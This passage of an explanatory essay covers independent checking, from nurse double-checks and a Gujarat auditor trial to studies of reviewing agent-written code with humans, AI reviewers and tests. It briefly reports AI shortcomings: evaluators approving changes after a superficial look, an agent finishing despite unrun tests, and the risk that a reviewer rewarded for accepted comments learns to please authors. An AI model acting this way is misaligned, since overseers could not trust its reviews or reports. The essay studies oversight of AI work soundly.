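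Earlier research seems to contradict this. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* summarises studies in which readers who couldn't see each other's decisions recalled more women and found more cancers. The results probably differ because of how disagreements were handled. If one reader's concern is enough for a recall, independent readers produce more recalls. In the English data, every disagreement went to arbitration, so when a second reader copied a recall instead of disagreeing, the case never reached the arbiter. The same could happen in a team that uses two reviewing agents and an arbiter if the second agent sees the first one's verdict.

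In Sweden's MASAI trial, the most recent large one, screening with less of this independence did at least as well as ordinary double reading. An AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University, the system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so they did not read the images independently of it. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a mammogram that led to no diagnosis. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 with ordinary double reading, among nearly 106,000 women assigned at random. The trial's own report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026),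 suggests considering the method for routine use.

The AI arm of MASAI changed both who read each image and what they saw, so the trial doesn't show that priming is harmless. Prompts from a source that finds cancers well may help radiologists more than they bias them, and having a second radiologist read only the riskiest images may do more good than having one read every image. Still, the result is evidence that independence isn't the only thing that matters in a second check.

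### Auditors paid by the factories they audit

The nurses and radiologists presumably wanted the right answer, but pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had reasons to prefer a wrong one, because the factories they audited chose and paid them. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire an outside firm to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. On paper, the regulator certified the auditors and could strike them off for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

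In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year randomised trial of 473 factories in two regions with the regulator. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

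The table compares the two groups using back-checks that the researchers arranged for both near the end of the trial. The dust figures are for particles from boiler chimneys.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees, from the factory | 45,000 rupees, from a central fund |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
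| Audit readings for dust just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for dust just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the usual system, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the dust limit, but 59% of back-check readings were above it. Many auditors had probably not taken the measurements, since the usual fee was well below the estimated cost of taking them.

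Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported higher pollution at the factories where the reform applied, so better auditors joining the reformed system can't explain the change. Under the usual system, a separate person with the right training and equipment already did the check, and the reports were still largely worthless.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the usual group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For a common measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was about 200 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30. The dirtiest factories made most of the reduction, which fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few extreme readings in the usual group account for part of the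 difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The trial doesn't show which part of the reform caused the effect, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and without random assignment, they would still want a reputation for leniency even if their work was back-checked. The researchers have some evidence on individual parts. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began, although the timing wasn't randomised. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate under the usual system after experiencing a back-check there.

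### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and spacecraft have a vocabulary for these differences. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, distinguishes three kinds of independence:

- **Technical independence** means that the checkers did not take part in development and form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. They also use their own tools where they can.
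- **Managerial independence** means that a separate organisation decides what to examine, by which methods and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval.
- **Financial independence** means that the developers don't control the checkers' budget, so they can't stop an awkward investigation by cutting its funds.

A second nurse who hears the dose before checking it has lost technical independence, even if a different manager pays her. Gujarat's auditors had technical independence, at least on paper, but not financial independence. Under the standard, Rajasekaran's harness compromised managerial independence because the generator helped write the agreement it was graded on.

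NASA has run a separate facility for independent verification in West Virginia since the 1990s. The facility's contribution is hard to measure because NASA assigns its work by risk, so missions that get independent verification differ from those that don't. Counting the faults it finds could overstate its contribution, because the developers might have found some of them later. A trial like the one in Gujarat would require NASA to withhold the service from some risky missions at random, which it has good reason not to do.

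### What could carry over to models

Hiding the first verdict is easier with models than with people. Two nurses at the same bedside talk to each other, and a radiologist may be able to look up a colleague's decision. A harness can leave the author's conclusion out of the reviewer's context every time without extra work. It should also leave out the agent's summary of its change ("added euro support in all five places"), which primes a reviewer much as hearing a dose aloud primes a nurse. The reviewer still needs the original request, which states what the change was for. The closest equivalent to an independent dose calculation would be to have the reviewer list the places that should change before it sees the author's edits.

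Back-checks should also work for AI reviewers. A team can have a more careful reviewer, or a person, repeat a random sample of an agent's reviews and use the results to decide how far to trust the agent. Anthropic already has people review a sample of its automated approvals. In Gujarat, back-checks gave the auditors a reason to be accurate and let the researchers measure their accuracy. Back-checks would still measure a model's accuracy even if they didn't affect how it reviewed. A file of the faults that a given model has previously missed is a fairly direct counterpart to Humphrey's personal checklist.

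The reasons people skip checks apply less well to models. A model has no other ward to get to and no career that a senior colleague could harm, so some causes of poor double-checking among nurses don't apply to it. But a model can approve a change after a superficial look for other reasons, as Rajasekaran's early evaluators did.

Pay and reputation have no clear counterpart for a reviewing agent. An auditor in Gujarat could lose next year's contract by reporting the truth, or lose a certificate by hiding it. A reviewing agent has no contract to lose, and telling it that its accuracy affects its pay would be an instruction, not an incentive. Training is the nearest equivalent, because developers can reward a model for verdicts that turn out to be right. But training happens before the reviewer starts work and leaves it with nothing to lose afterwards. Training can also recreate the auditors'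 problem, since a reviewer rewarded for comments that authors accept would learn to please the party it examines.

The people around the model do respond to money and reputation. They choose the reviewing agent, write its instructions and decide when to overrule it. If the team that has to ship the euro feature by Friday makes these decisions, it can switch to a more lenient reviewer or soften the instructions after an inconvenient rejection, much as a factory could look for a more lenient auditor. A company that wants its reviewing agents to be financially and managerially independent would have to let someone who isn't responsible for the deadline choose and configure them.

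## Whether people can find the faults in code written by agents

A company can keep deadline pressure out of a review by letting someone who doesn't have the deadline decide, but this helps only if that person can find the faults. Researchers studied how well people find faults in each other's code long before agents wrote any, and the results depended heavily on the kind of review.

### Formal inspection and ordinary review

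Michael Fagan of IBM described the strictest kind of review in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). About four people with assigned roles studied the material, then met under a trained moderator. One of them explained the program piece by piece while the others looked for errors, at very roughly a hundred statements an hour. On one business program, inspections of the design and code found 82% of all the errors eventually found in it. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because it leaves out errors that nobody found. In a separate comparison, inspected code showed 38% fewer errors in later testing than similar code reviewed in informal walkthroughs.

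Few teams work like this now. In the lighter review that replaced it, one or two colleagues read the change on their screens when they have time. Houck's figure, that 14% of review comments concern defects, comes from *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), in which Bacchelli and Bird classified 570 comments at Microsoft. The largest group, 29%, suggested improvements to the code, such as making it easier to read. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, also at Microsoft, gave a similar figure, about 15%, in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015). They added that comments become less useful when a change touches many files.

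These percentages are shares of comments, whereas Fagan's 82% is a share of errors. They therefore don't show that review misses most bugs, although people often cite them as evidence that it does. If a change contains one defect and a reviewer points it out in one of seven comments, only 14% of the comments concern defects, even though the reviewer has found every defect in the change.

Formal inspection of everything that agents write would take a great deal of labor. At a hundred lines an hour, Lopopolo's million lines would take 10,000 hours of meetings. With four people in each meeting, nearly 50 people would have to work full time for five months, which is as long as a handful of engineers and their agents took to produce the code. So when people review agents' work, they almost always do a light review, and sometimes they don't review it at all. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked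 at 230 agent pull requests that well-established GitHub projects merged in May and June 2026, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. The median pull request by Codex was merged after 11 minutes. The sample is small, but it suggests less human review than the LeadDev survey, in which most respondents said that developers still review most AI-generated code.

### Thirty-six programmers and an agent that made mistakes

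*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what people notice. The study began with interviews of 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked its work less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when it had done well so far. Some did this deliberately, but others realised only afterwards, including one who discovered that an article the AI had cited didn't exist.

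For the main experiment, the researchers recruited people aged 19 to 35 who knew at least basic Python. Each of the 36 people included in the final analysis did six short tasks with a coding agent that edited the program directly. They could read and change the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. Before they could hand in a task, their code had to pass automated checks. They couldn't see what these checks tested, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

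The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had an obvious error, which made the checks fail and produced a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Each of the two rounds had one task of each kind, and participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round.

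Participants easily spotted the errors that made the checks fail, but they fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). The table shows how much this varied between tasks. Confidence is the participants' average rating, from 1 to 5, of how sure they were that their solution met all the requirements.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
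| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Build a queue from a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Report the status of machines | Keeps a machine's first listed reading instead of the latest one | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from every class after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
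| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges a class with one that starts as it ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

The 39% therefore depends a good deal on which defects the researchers chose. With six defects like the ignored refunds, people would have looked like fairly good reviewers. The defect that all but one participant missed was a one-character error, "less than or equal to" where the program needed "less than".

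### Checking without testing the right thing

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had done something beyond the compulsory checks. But many reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. Neither would necessarily reveal that the code ignored refunds, and nor would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. To find this defect, the participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund for the same member, and notice that the total wasn't zero.

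Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got towards fixing the defects. Participants failed to fix 43 defects, and in 29 of these cases the participant never examined a specific risk in the requirements. In five cases, the participant examined a plausible risk that was unrelated to the defect. In another five, the participant produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. In the last four, the participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

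The main difficulty was deciding what to test. One participant who succeeded noticed that the supplied example had no tags with mixed capitals, tried some, and saw the program fail. At the invoicing company, a reviewer would test the yearly summary only if they remembered that the program produces one.

### Confidence, time and skill

In 34 of the 43 failures, or 79%, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, people who missed a defect were nearly as confident as people who fixed one, at 4.12 against 4.30 in the first round. Seeing their first-round results hardly lowered their confidence in the second. Dissanayake and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kaufman and colleagues, whose title calls programmers "poor and overconfident judges" of assertions written by models. (An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true when the program runs.)

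Participants were better at judging how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen of them fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the defect they fixed. These ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. A team would learn little by asking reviewers how sure they are, but it might learn something by asking whether they checked this change as carefully as usual.

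People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes may be a result of finding the defect rather than the reason they found it, because the times cover the whole task, including fixing the defect and testing the fix. Participants also weren't typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% where they didn't, which fits the idea that they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

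More skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, even for people who delegate to them every day. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. But only seven participants were advanced, and they fixed eight defects out of 14. If they had fixed two fewer, their figure would have been 43%, close to that of the intermediate group. Participants also rated their own skill, so the groups may not reflect actual ability.

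The improvement between rounds, from 27.8% to 51.4%, is the most encouraging result. People were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but their checks exposed the defect more often, and they were much better at recognising it when they saw it. It's unclear how much of this would carry over to ordinary work. After the first round, participants knew that code that passed the checks could still be wrong, and one said they had begun to suspect a trap. Programmers at work don't usually find out within an hour which of their approvals were mistakes.

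An obvious failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious error, but only one of 11 when there was a correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the effect is real, people reviewing a good agent would seldom be this careful, because most of its changes follow another correct change.

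The experiment supports part of Monperrus's prediction that people will approve an agent's code because it looks right and passes its tests. It doesn't show that agents' faults are harder to find than people's, since nobody reviewed code by a human author. The participants were also supervising an agent on a task they had just been given, whereas a reviewer on a real project would know the program and might have to keep working with the result. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem to deserve as much effort.

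### What happened when firms adopted agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), provides evidence from real projects. It uses data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking what engineering teams do. The data include code changes, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a program in which teams record work and mark it as resolved when it's finished.

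Chen and Stratton compare changes at firms that adopted coding agents with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. This works if both groups would have changed in similar ways without agents. They argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and trials take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons unrelated to how fast the firms are growing. The method can't rule out that a firm changed something else, such as its review rules, when it adopted agents.

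A preliminary version of the paper, described by Jellyfish, covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and the November version 655. The table shows the estimated effects of adopting agents in the August and November versions. The August figures for review come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article written by AI. All the November figures come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

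| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Data run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Jira tasks resolved | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The August version rules out a rise of more than 12% in finished work, so the November estimate is just above that limit. The newer data come from a different sample of firms and include five more months, in which firms had better agents and more practice with them. In both versions, firms wrote much more code than before but finished only a little more work. Larger tasks don't seem to explain this, because Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average.

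*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a separate study of GitHub developers, found a similar pattern. It estimates that successive kinds of AI tool, up to autonomous agents, together raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. Pipeline Mag cites different figures from the same work, with increases of 240% in commits, 80% in projects and 30% in releases. Review is only one of the things that stand between a commit and a release, so this study provides less evidence about reviewers than the Jellyfish data do.

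### More changes or worse ones

The two main explanations for the longer reviews are that reviewers have more changes to get through, or that each change needs more work before they can accept it. A firm can fix the first problem by adding reviewers, but the second requires the agents to write better code.

Extra volume can lengthen waits by more than one might expect. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to verdict is

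T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of changes a reviewer can handle in a week and λ is the number that arrive. A reviewer who can handle ten and receives six takes an average of 1/4 of a week. If 23% more arrive, λ rises to about 7.4, and the average becomes 1/2.6 of a week, which is 54% longer. The rise of 49% in the August version could therefore come from volume alone, without any fall in the quality of the code. One firm's experience is similar. Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, reports that after his company, Assembled, adopted agents, the median wait for a first review went from 3.5 hours to more than 16.

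But volume doesn't explain why reviews took longer once they began, or why reviewers asked for changes more often. According to Woodruff, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the active review then took 58.5% longer. In the August version, the share of pull requests on which a reviewer asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. The average pull request was no larger than before, so size doesn't explain the increase. However, Jellyfish's own earlier research had found that AI-assisted pull requests contained 18% more code, which is hard to reconcile with this. Pipeline Mag concludes that agents' drafts arrive less finished than people's did.

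That's a reasonable reading, but two other things could have contributed. First, firms may have become stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-generated commits caused outages, new rules required a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code. This is one account from 21 interviews. Such a rule can also delay work, since only one senior engineer could approve changes to the junior's project, and that engineer looked at the junior's work about once a week.

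Some of the additional comments may also come from AI tools, which Pipeline Mag reports were writing 23.3% of review comments by March 2026. Suppose the economists' count includes these, and a team that used to get 100 comments now gets 135 on the same number of pull requests. AI tools would then have written about 31 of them and people about 104, hardly more than before. This calculation is rough because the two figures may not cover the same firms and months, and AI comments wouldn't explain the longer reviews. Still, it means the number of comments is weak evidence of how carefully people are reading.

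Woodruff, a software developer, had written a few days earlier that teams flooded with agents' code mostly turn review into a rubber stamp, but he withdrew this after reading the November version. Firms had moved people towards review, with an estimated 43.4% more labour going into reviewing and 22.7% less into coding. There were about a third more pull requests, but the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so each pull request led to fewer reported bugs than before. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching the additional faults and sending them back.

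He may be right, but the data don't show which faults the reviewers caught or whether their requests for changes were justified. A firm that commissions this kind of analysis may be better run than most, as Woodruff points out, and the paper has no data on outages. Silent defects also take the longest to appear in a count of bug reports. If the reviewer missed the dollar signs in the yearly summary, nobody would report a bug until the year ended.

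### Whether help makes reviewers better

An AI critic can point out possible faults to a human reviewer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT. The critic caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review the code, and on naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone but made fewer false claims, so they helped mainly by discarding false alarms. The models and errors in the study are more than two years old, and today's agents make fewer of the simple mistakes that a person or a critic would easily find.

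There is little evidence on how much AI reviewers help people at work. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of the firms in the August data had used an AI review tool, but that these tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, so the longer reviews mostly reflect people working without one. Jellyfish reports that among its own engineers using Bugbot, an AI reviewer, reviewers asked for 39% fewer changes, and developers had 20% fewer bugs each while more than doubling their output. But pull requests by Bugbot's users were 82% smaller than those of colleagues who didn't use it, and a small change gives a reviewer less to object to. The figures can't show whether the AI reviewer or the size of the changes made the difference, or whether the engineers who chose to use Bugbot were already more careful.

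The most common recommendation is to make changes smaller. Woodruff advises authors to generate half as much code and to limit the size of each change, and the work at Microsoft offers some support for this. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that it won't be enough. Each of its tasks involved a single function, far less code than most real pull requests contain, and participants still missed 61% of the silent defects. Splitting the euro change into five pull requests, one for each special case, would make each one easier to check. But none of the five would include the yearly summary, and a reviewer who saw them on different days might be less likely to notice that they follow the same pattern.

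Explanations can help people judge an AI's answer, but a good explanation can also persuade them to accept a wrong one. Seeing the answer can also narrow what people look at, as seeing a colleague's answer can with nurses. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that "cognitive forcing", such as having people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer, reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The experiment was about choosing ingredients for meals, and a code reviewer can't practically write the whole change before reading the agent's version. But a person, like a reviewing model, could list the places a currency affects before opening the agent's edits.

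Dissanayake and colleagues suggest something similar, which they haven't yet tested. An interface could show what the passing checks establish and which requirements nobody has tested, and help people build a test and interpret the result. This fits their finding that most failures came from not testing a specific requirement. Such an interface would help with the refunds, because the written brief mentioned them, but it would help with the yearly summary only if the request or the person preparing the list mentioned yearly summaries.

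### Skilled reviewers and large changes

The reviewer who matters most to a company is an experienced engineer who knows the program and has to judge a change of several hundred lines. This case has the least controlled evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* could count the defects people missed because the researchers had planted them, but it used small tasks and only seven advanced programmers. Chen and Stratton studied hundreds of thousands of engineers working on real programs, but had no way to count the defects those engineers missed.

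These engineers may do better than the participants in the experiment. People with more skill found defects more easily, and Woodruff reports that at the firms in the November data, 82.8% of reviews were by someone who already knew the code. Such an engineer might remember the yearly summary from having once repaired it. But maintainers also know their own projects, and they had accepted the code behind every bug on Paina and colleagues' list.

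Familiarity is also hard to increase. A firm can move engineers from writing to reviewing within a week, but they take much longer to get to know a part of the system well, and they learned much of what they know by writing code. If agents write most of the code, fewer people will learn the system that way. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed already felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty". Nobody has yet followed a team for long enough to see whether its reviews get worse.

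Firms have a strong reason to hurry their reviewers. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton's model projects that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its present speed, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Five-year projections from a model like this are little more than illustrations, but managers will notice the gap. Assembled has already built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes. Woodruff worries that firms will shorten their approval times by reading less, since managers would see the same figures as if the reviewers had become better at their work.

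A firm could find out which had happened by testing its reviewers on real changes to code they know, some made by agents and some by people. Some of the changes would contain faults that were discovered only later. The firm would count how many of these faults the reviewers caught and how many sound changes they rejected. It would need to choose engineers who hadn't heard about the faults and give them only as much time as they usually have for a review.

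## Whether tests, execution and proofs can replace a reviewer's opinion

An engineer who reviews the euro change may not remember that the program also prints a yearly summary. If the project has a test that prints the summary for a customer with euro invoices and checks the total, the test fails even if nobody remembers. On one view, who reviews a change therefore matters less than whether somebody can check the disputed point, because a lenient reviewer and a strict one would both have to accept the test's result.

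The idea is much older than coding agents, and *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces it through several decades of computer science. Blum and Kannan's 1995 work on program checking explains why checking an answer can take less computation than finding it. For example, a computer may need years to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but it can confirm them almost instantly by multiplying them together. In 1996, Necula and Lee described proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a safety rule, such as never writing to another program's memory. The computer that receives the program checks the proof before running the program. A false proof fails the check, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the author.

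Both methods need an exact statement of what to check. A code change usually comes with a paragraph of ordinary English.

### Three kinds of evidence about a change

Guo and colleagues asked when a small or older model can reliably review the work of a stronger coding agent. They distinguish three kinds of evidence that a reviewer might get:

- **Testimony** is what the agent itself wrote, including its summary, the record of its work and any test output in that record.
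- **Structured evidence** is material that the review software has selected and organised but not checked, such as a list of requirements that the change may have missed.
- **Grounded evidence** comes from a check that the review software ran, such as a test or a static analysis, which looks for errors in code without running it.

They call a disputed requirement "groundable" if an independent check available to the reviewer can determine whether the change meets it.

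The main data are 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve issues from SWE-bench. Of these, 101 failed the benchmark's official tests, which the agent never saw. In 76 of the failures, the patch left out something the issue required. In nine, the patch broke something that had worked before, and in the other 16 the agent changed no code.

One omission was in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The issue asked for a database filter to reject any value other than True or False. The agent added a guard that raises an error if the value is not in the list (True, False). The guard looks right but lets the number 1 through, because Python treats 1 as equal to True. The agent had written a test that gives the filter a 1 and expects an error, but its attempts to run the test failed for technical reasons, and it finished anyway. Running the test would have exposed the fault, but a reviewer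 reading the patch had no evidence that it passed, except that the agent had included it.

Guo and colleagues showed this Django patch to Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of their six reviewers, and took five votes with each set of evidence. When the model saw only the issue and the edits, it accepted the patch all five times. When it also had structured notes, which mentioned that checking membership of a list of True and False can behave oddly with 0 and 1, it rejected the patch all five times. But with such notes, it also rejected about three quarters of the acceptable patches. When it had the official test result as well, it again rejected the Django patch every time, and it rejected none of the acceptable patches.

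### Why unchecked evidence makes reviewers suspicious of everything

The other patches showed a similar pattern. On the 32 Django tasks that Guo and colleagues used to design their method, Llama accepted all nine omissions when it saw only the edits. With structured notes, GPT-4.1 rejected 10 of the 11 faulty patches (0.91), but it also rejected 18 of the 21 acceptable ones (an over-rejection rate of 0.86).

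Notes help if they correctly name what a patch is missing. Guo and colleagues made 15 faulty patches, each by deleting one branch of the logic from a correct patch. Llama caught 7% of them with ordinary structured notes and 100% when the notes named the missing branch. Finding out what is missing is hard, and a model that guesses will also report plausible omissions in correct patches.

Cuadron and Gupta found the same weakness in newer models. They had ten models review pairs of implementations by the same agent, one that met the request and one that didn't. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it rejected only 23% of the wrong implementations, along with 8% of the right ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of the wrong ones and 58% of the right ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them. The reviewers could run code, and in at least 94% of reviews they wrote tests that ran. But running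 tests doesn't support a verdict if they miss the behaviour in question, and even the best reviewer's tests failed the wrong version and passed the right one in only 13% of pairs.

### What reviewers do with the official test results

Guo and colleagues then gave their six reviewers the official test results. They used the 32 Django tasks to choose how to present the results to each reviewer and evaluated the reviewers on the other 122, with 90 faulty patches and 32 acceptable ones.

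| Reviewer | Catch, structured notes | Over-rejection, structured notes | Catch, official results | Over-rejection, official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Two reviewers classified all 122 cases correctly, but they had seen the results of the same official tests that decided which patches counted as faulty. A few lines of ordinary code could have done the same. Guo and colleagues therefore call the result an upper bound. The experiment still shows that a reviewer's size matters less than the evidence it is given. With official results, the 8-billion-parameter Llama did better than a Qwen model nine times its size.

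Llama still rejected one correct patch, for a PHP program, in all five votes. In most of them, it quoted the line showing that the official tests had passed, but gave their failure as its reason for rejecting the patch. Guo and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and examined 198 of its wrong rejections. In 173, the model's reasons contradicted the evidence it cited. If a test result settles the question, having software act on it directly is safer than having a model read it and form an opinion.

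Official tests can also pass a faulty patch. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, points out that such tests check only part of the behaviour a task requires. Some of the patches that Guo and colleagues counted as acceptable may therefore have faults that no test covers, and a reviewer would have been right to reject those.

### When nobody has written the tests

A team reviewing a new change doesn't have official tests for it. Guo and colleagues therefore built a procedure that makes its own checks and asks a model only when they run out:

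1. If the agent changed no code, the software rejects the change.
2. If static analysis finds an error that the patch caused, the software rejects the change.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a test from the issue and the patch. The software runs it on the code without the patch and discards it unless it fails because the requested behaviour is missing. It then runs the test on the code with the patch, accepts the change if the test passes and rejects it if the test fails.
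4. If no usable test exists, Llama votes five times on whether to accept the change. It may also answer "uncertain".

On 121 of the held-out cases, the catch rate fell to 0.76 and the over-rejection rate rose to 0.66. Llama alone, with structured notes, had a catch rate of 0.70 and an over-rejection rate of 0.75 on nearly the same cases, so adding the automatic checks made only a modest difference. Results on 59 patches by a Gemini agent were similar.

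One reason is that the procedure was meant to replace opinion with evidence but still relied on opinion in most cases. The checks in its first three steps decided only 36 of the 121 cases, and roughly 15 of those were submissions with no code. Llama judged the other 85 and made 19 of the 21 wrong rejections.

The generated tests were also weak. Of the patches that failed one, 82% were faulty. Only 30% of those that passed were acceptable, about the same share as among all held-out patches that changed any code, so a pass was hardly evidence that a patch was acceptable. Both percentages are rough because only about 20 patches reached a verdict this way. Guo and colleagues conclude that a failure can support a rejection, but that nobody should accept a change because it passed one generated test.

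### How a test can repeat its author's mistake

Whoever writes a test has to know the right result, even when the test is simple. For example, German invoices normally show 100 euros as "100,00 €". An agent that doesn't think of this will write a program that prints "€100.00" and a test that expects it. The test will pass because it contains the same mistake as the program.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a model's own faulty code affects the tests it writes afterwards. They had five models solve short programming exercises, kept faulty solutions and asked the same models to write tests. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the conversation that contained the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new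 conversation from the task description alone detected about 25%.

The usual measures of a test suite would not have revealed this difference. Both sets of tests ran more than 95% of the lines of code on average. Tests by models that had seen the code often triggered the faulty behaviour at a higher rate, which suggests that these tests expected the wrong results. When Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code and then questioned its own first set of tests, it ended up with almost twice as many tests as it wrote from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults. Even 25% is low, partly because the researchers had left out the faults that were easiest to find.

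A test with the wrong expectation can do more harm than no test. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) calls a test misguided if it passes on a buggy program and fails on the corrected one. If someone at the invoicing company later corrects the format to "100,00 €", the agent's test will fail and make the correction look like a mistake. When models in that study wrote tests from buggy code, only 3% of the tests exposed the bug.

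### Requiring the test to fail first

One remedy is to have the agent write the test before the code. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) describes instructing an agent to write a test, confirm that it reproduces the reported bug, and only then write the fix. Guo and colleagues' third step and the double run in Mohsin and colleagues' search make the same check after the code is written, by running the test on the old code.

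This rule removes tests that would have passed anyway, but it can't correct a wrong expectation. The old invoicing program prints "$100.00", so a test that expects "€100.00" fails before the change and passes after it, as the rule requires. A test that expects "100,00 €" would also fail before the change, so somebody has to know which format the customers need.

Guo and colleagues give examples of two other failures. For one Django issue, the generated test failed on the old code and passed on the patch, but the patch still failed the official tests because it lacked other behaviour the issue required. For another issue, the generated test was stricter than the issue required. It failed on the old code, the agent's patch and the fix that Django's developers had written.

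The rule also doesn't work for behaviour that should stay the same. A test that dollar invoices still show dollars should pass before the euro change, so the rule would discard it. Cuadron and Gupta found that breaking something the request didn't mention was the most common cause of failure for nine of their ten models. Teams therefore need to keep running their existing tests, which help only where they already cover the behaviour that breaks.

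### How much agents' own tests are worth

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 attempts at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote new test files for 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote new test files for 97.6%. The two models also differ in ability, so Chen and colleagues changed the instructions for four models and ran the tasks again.

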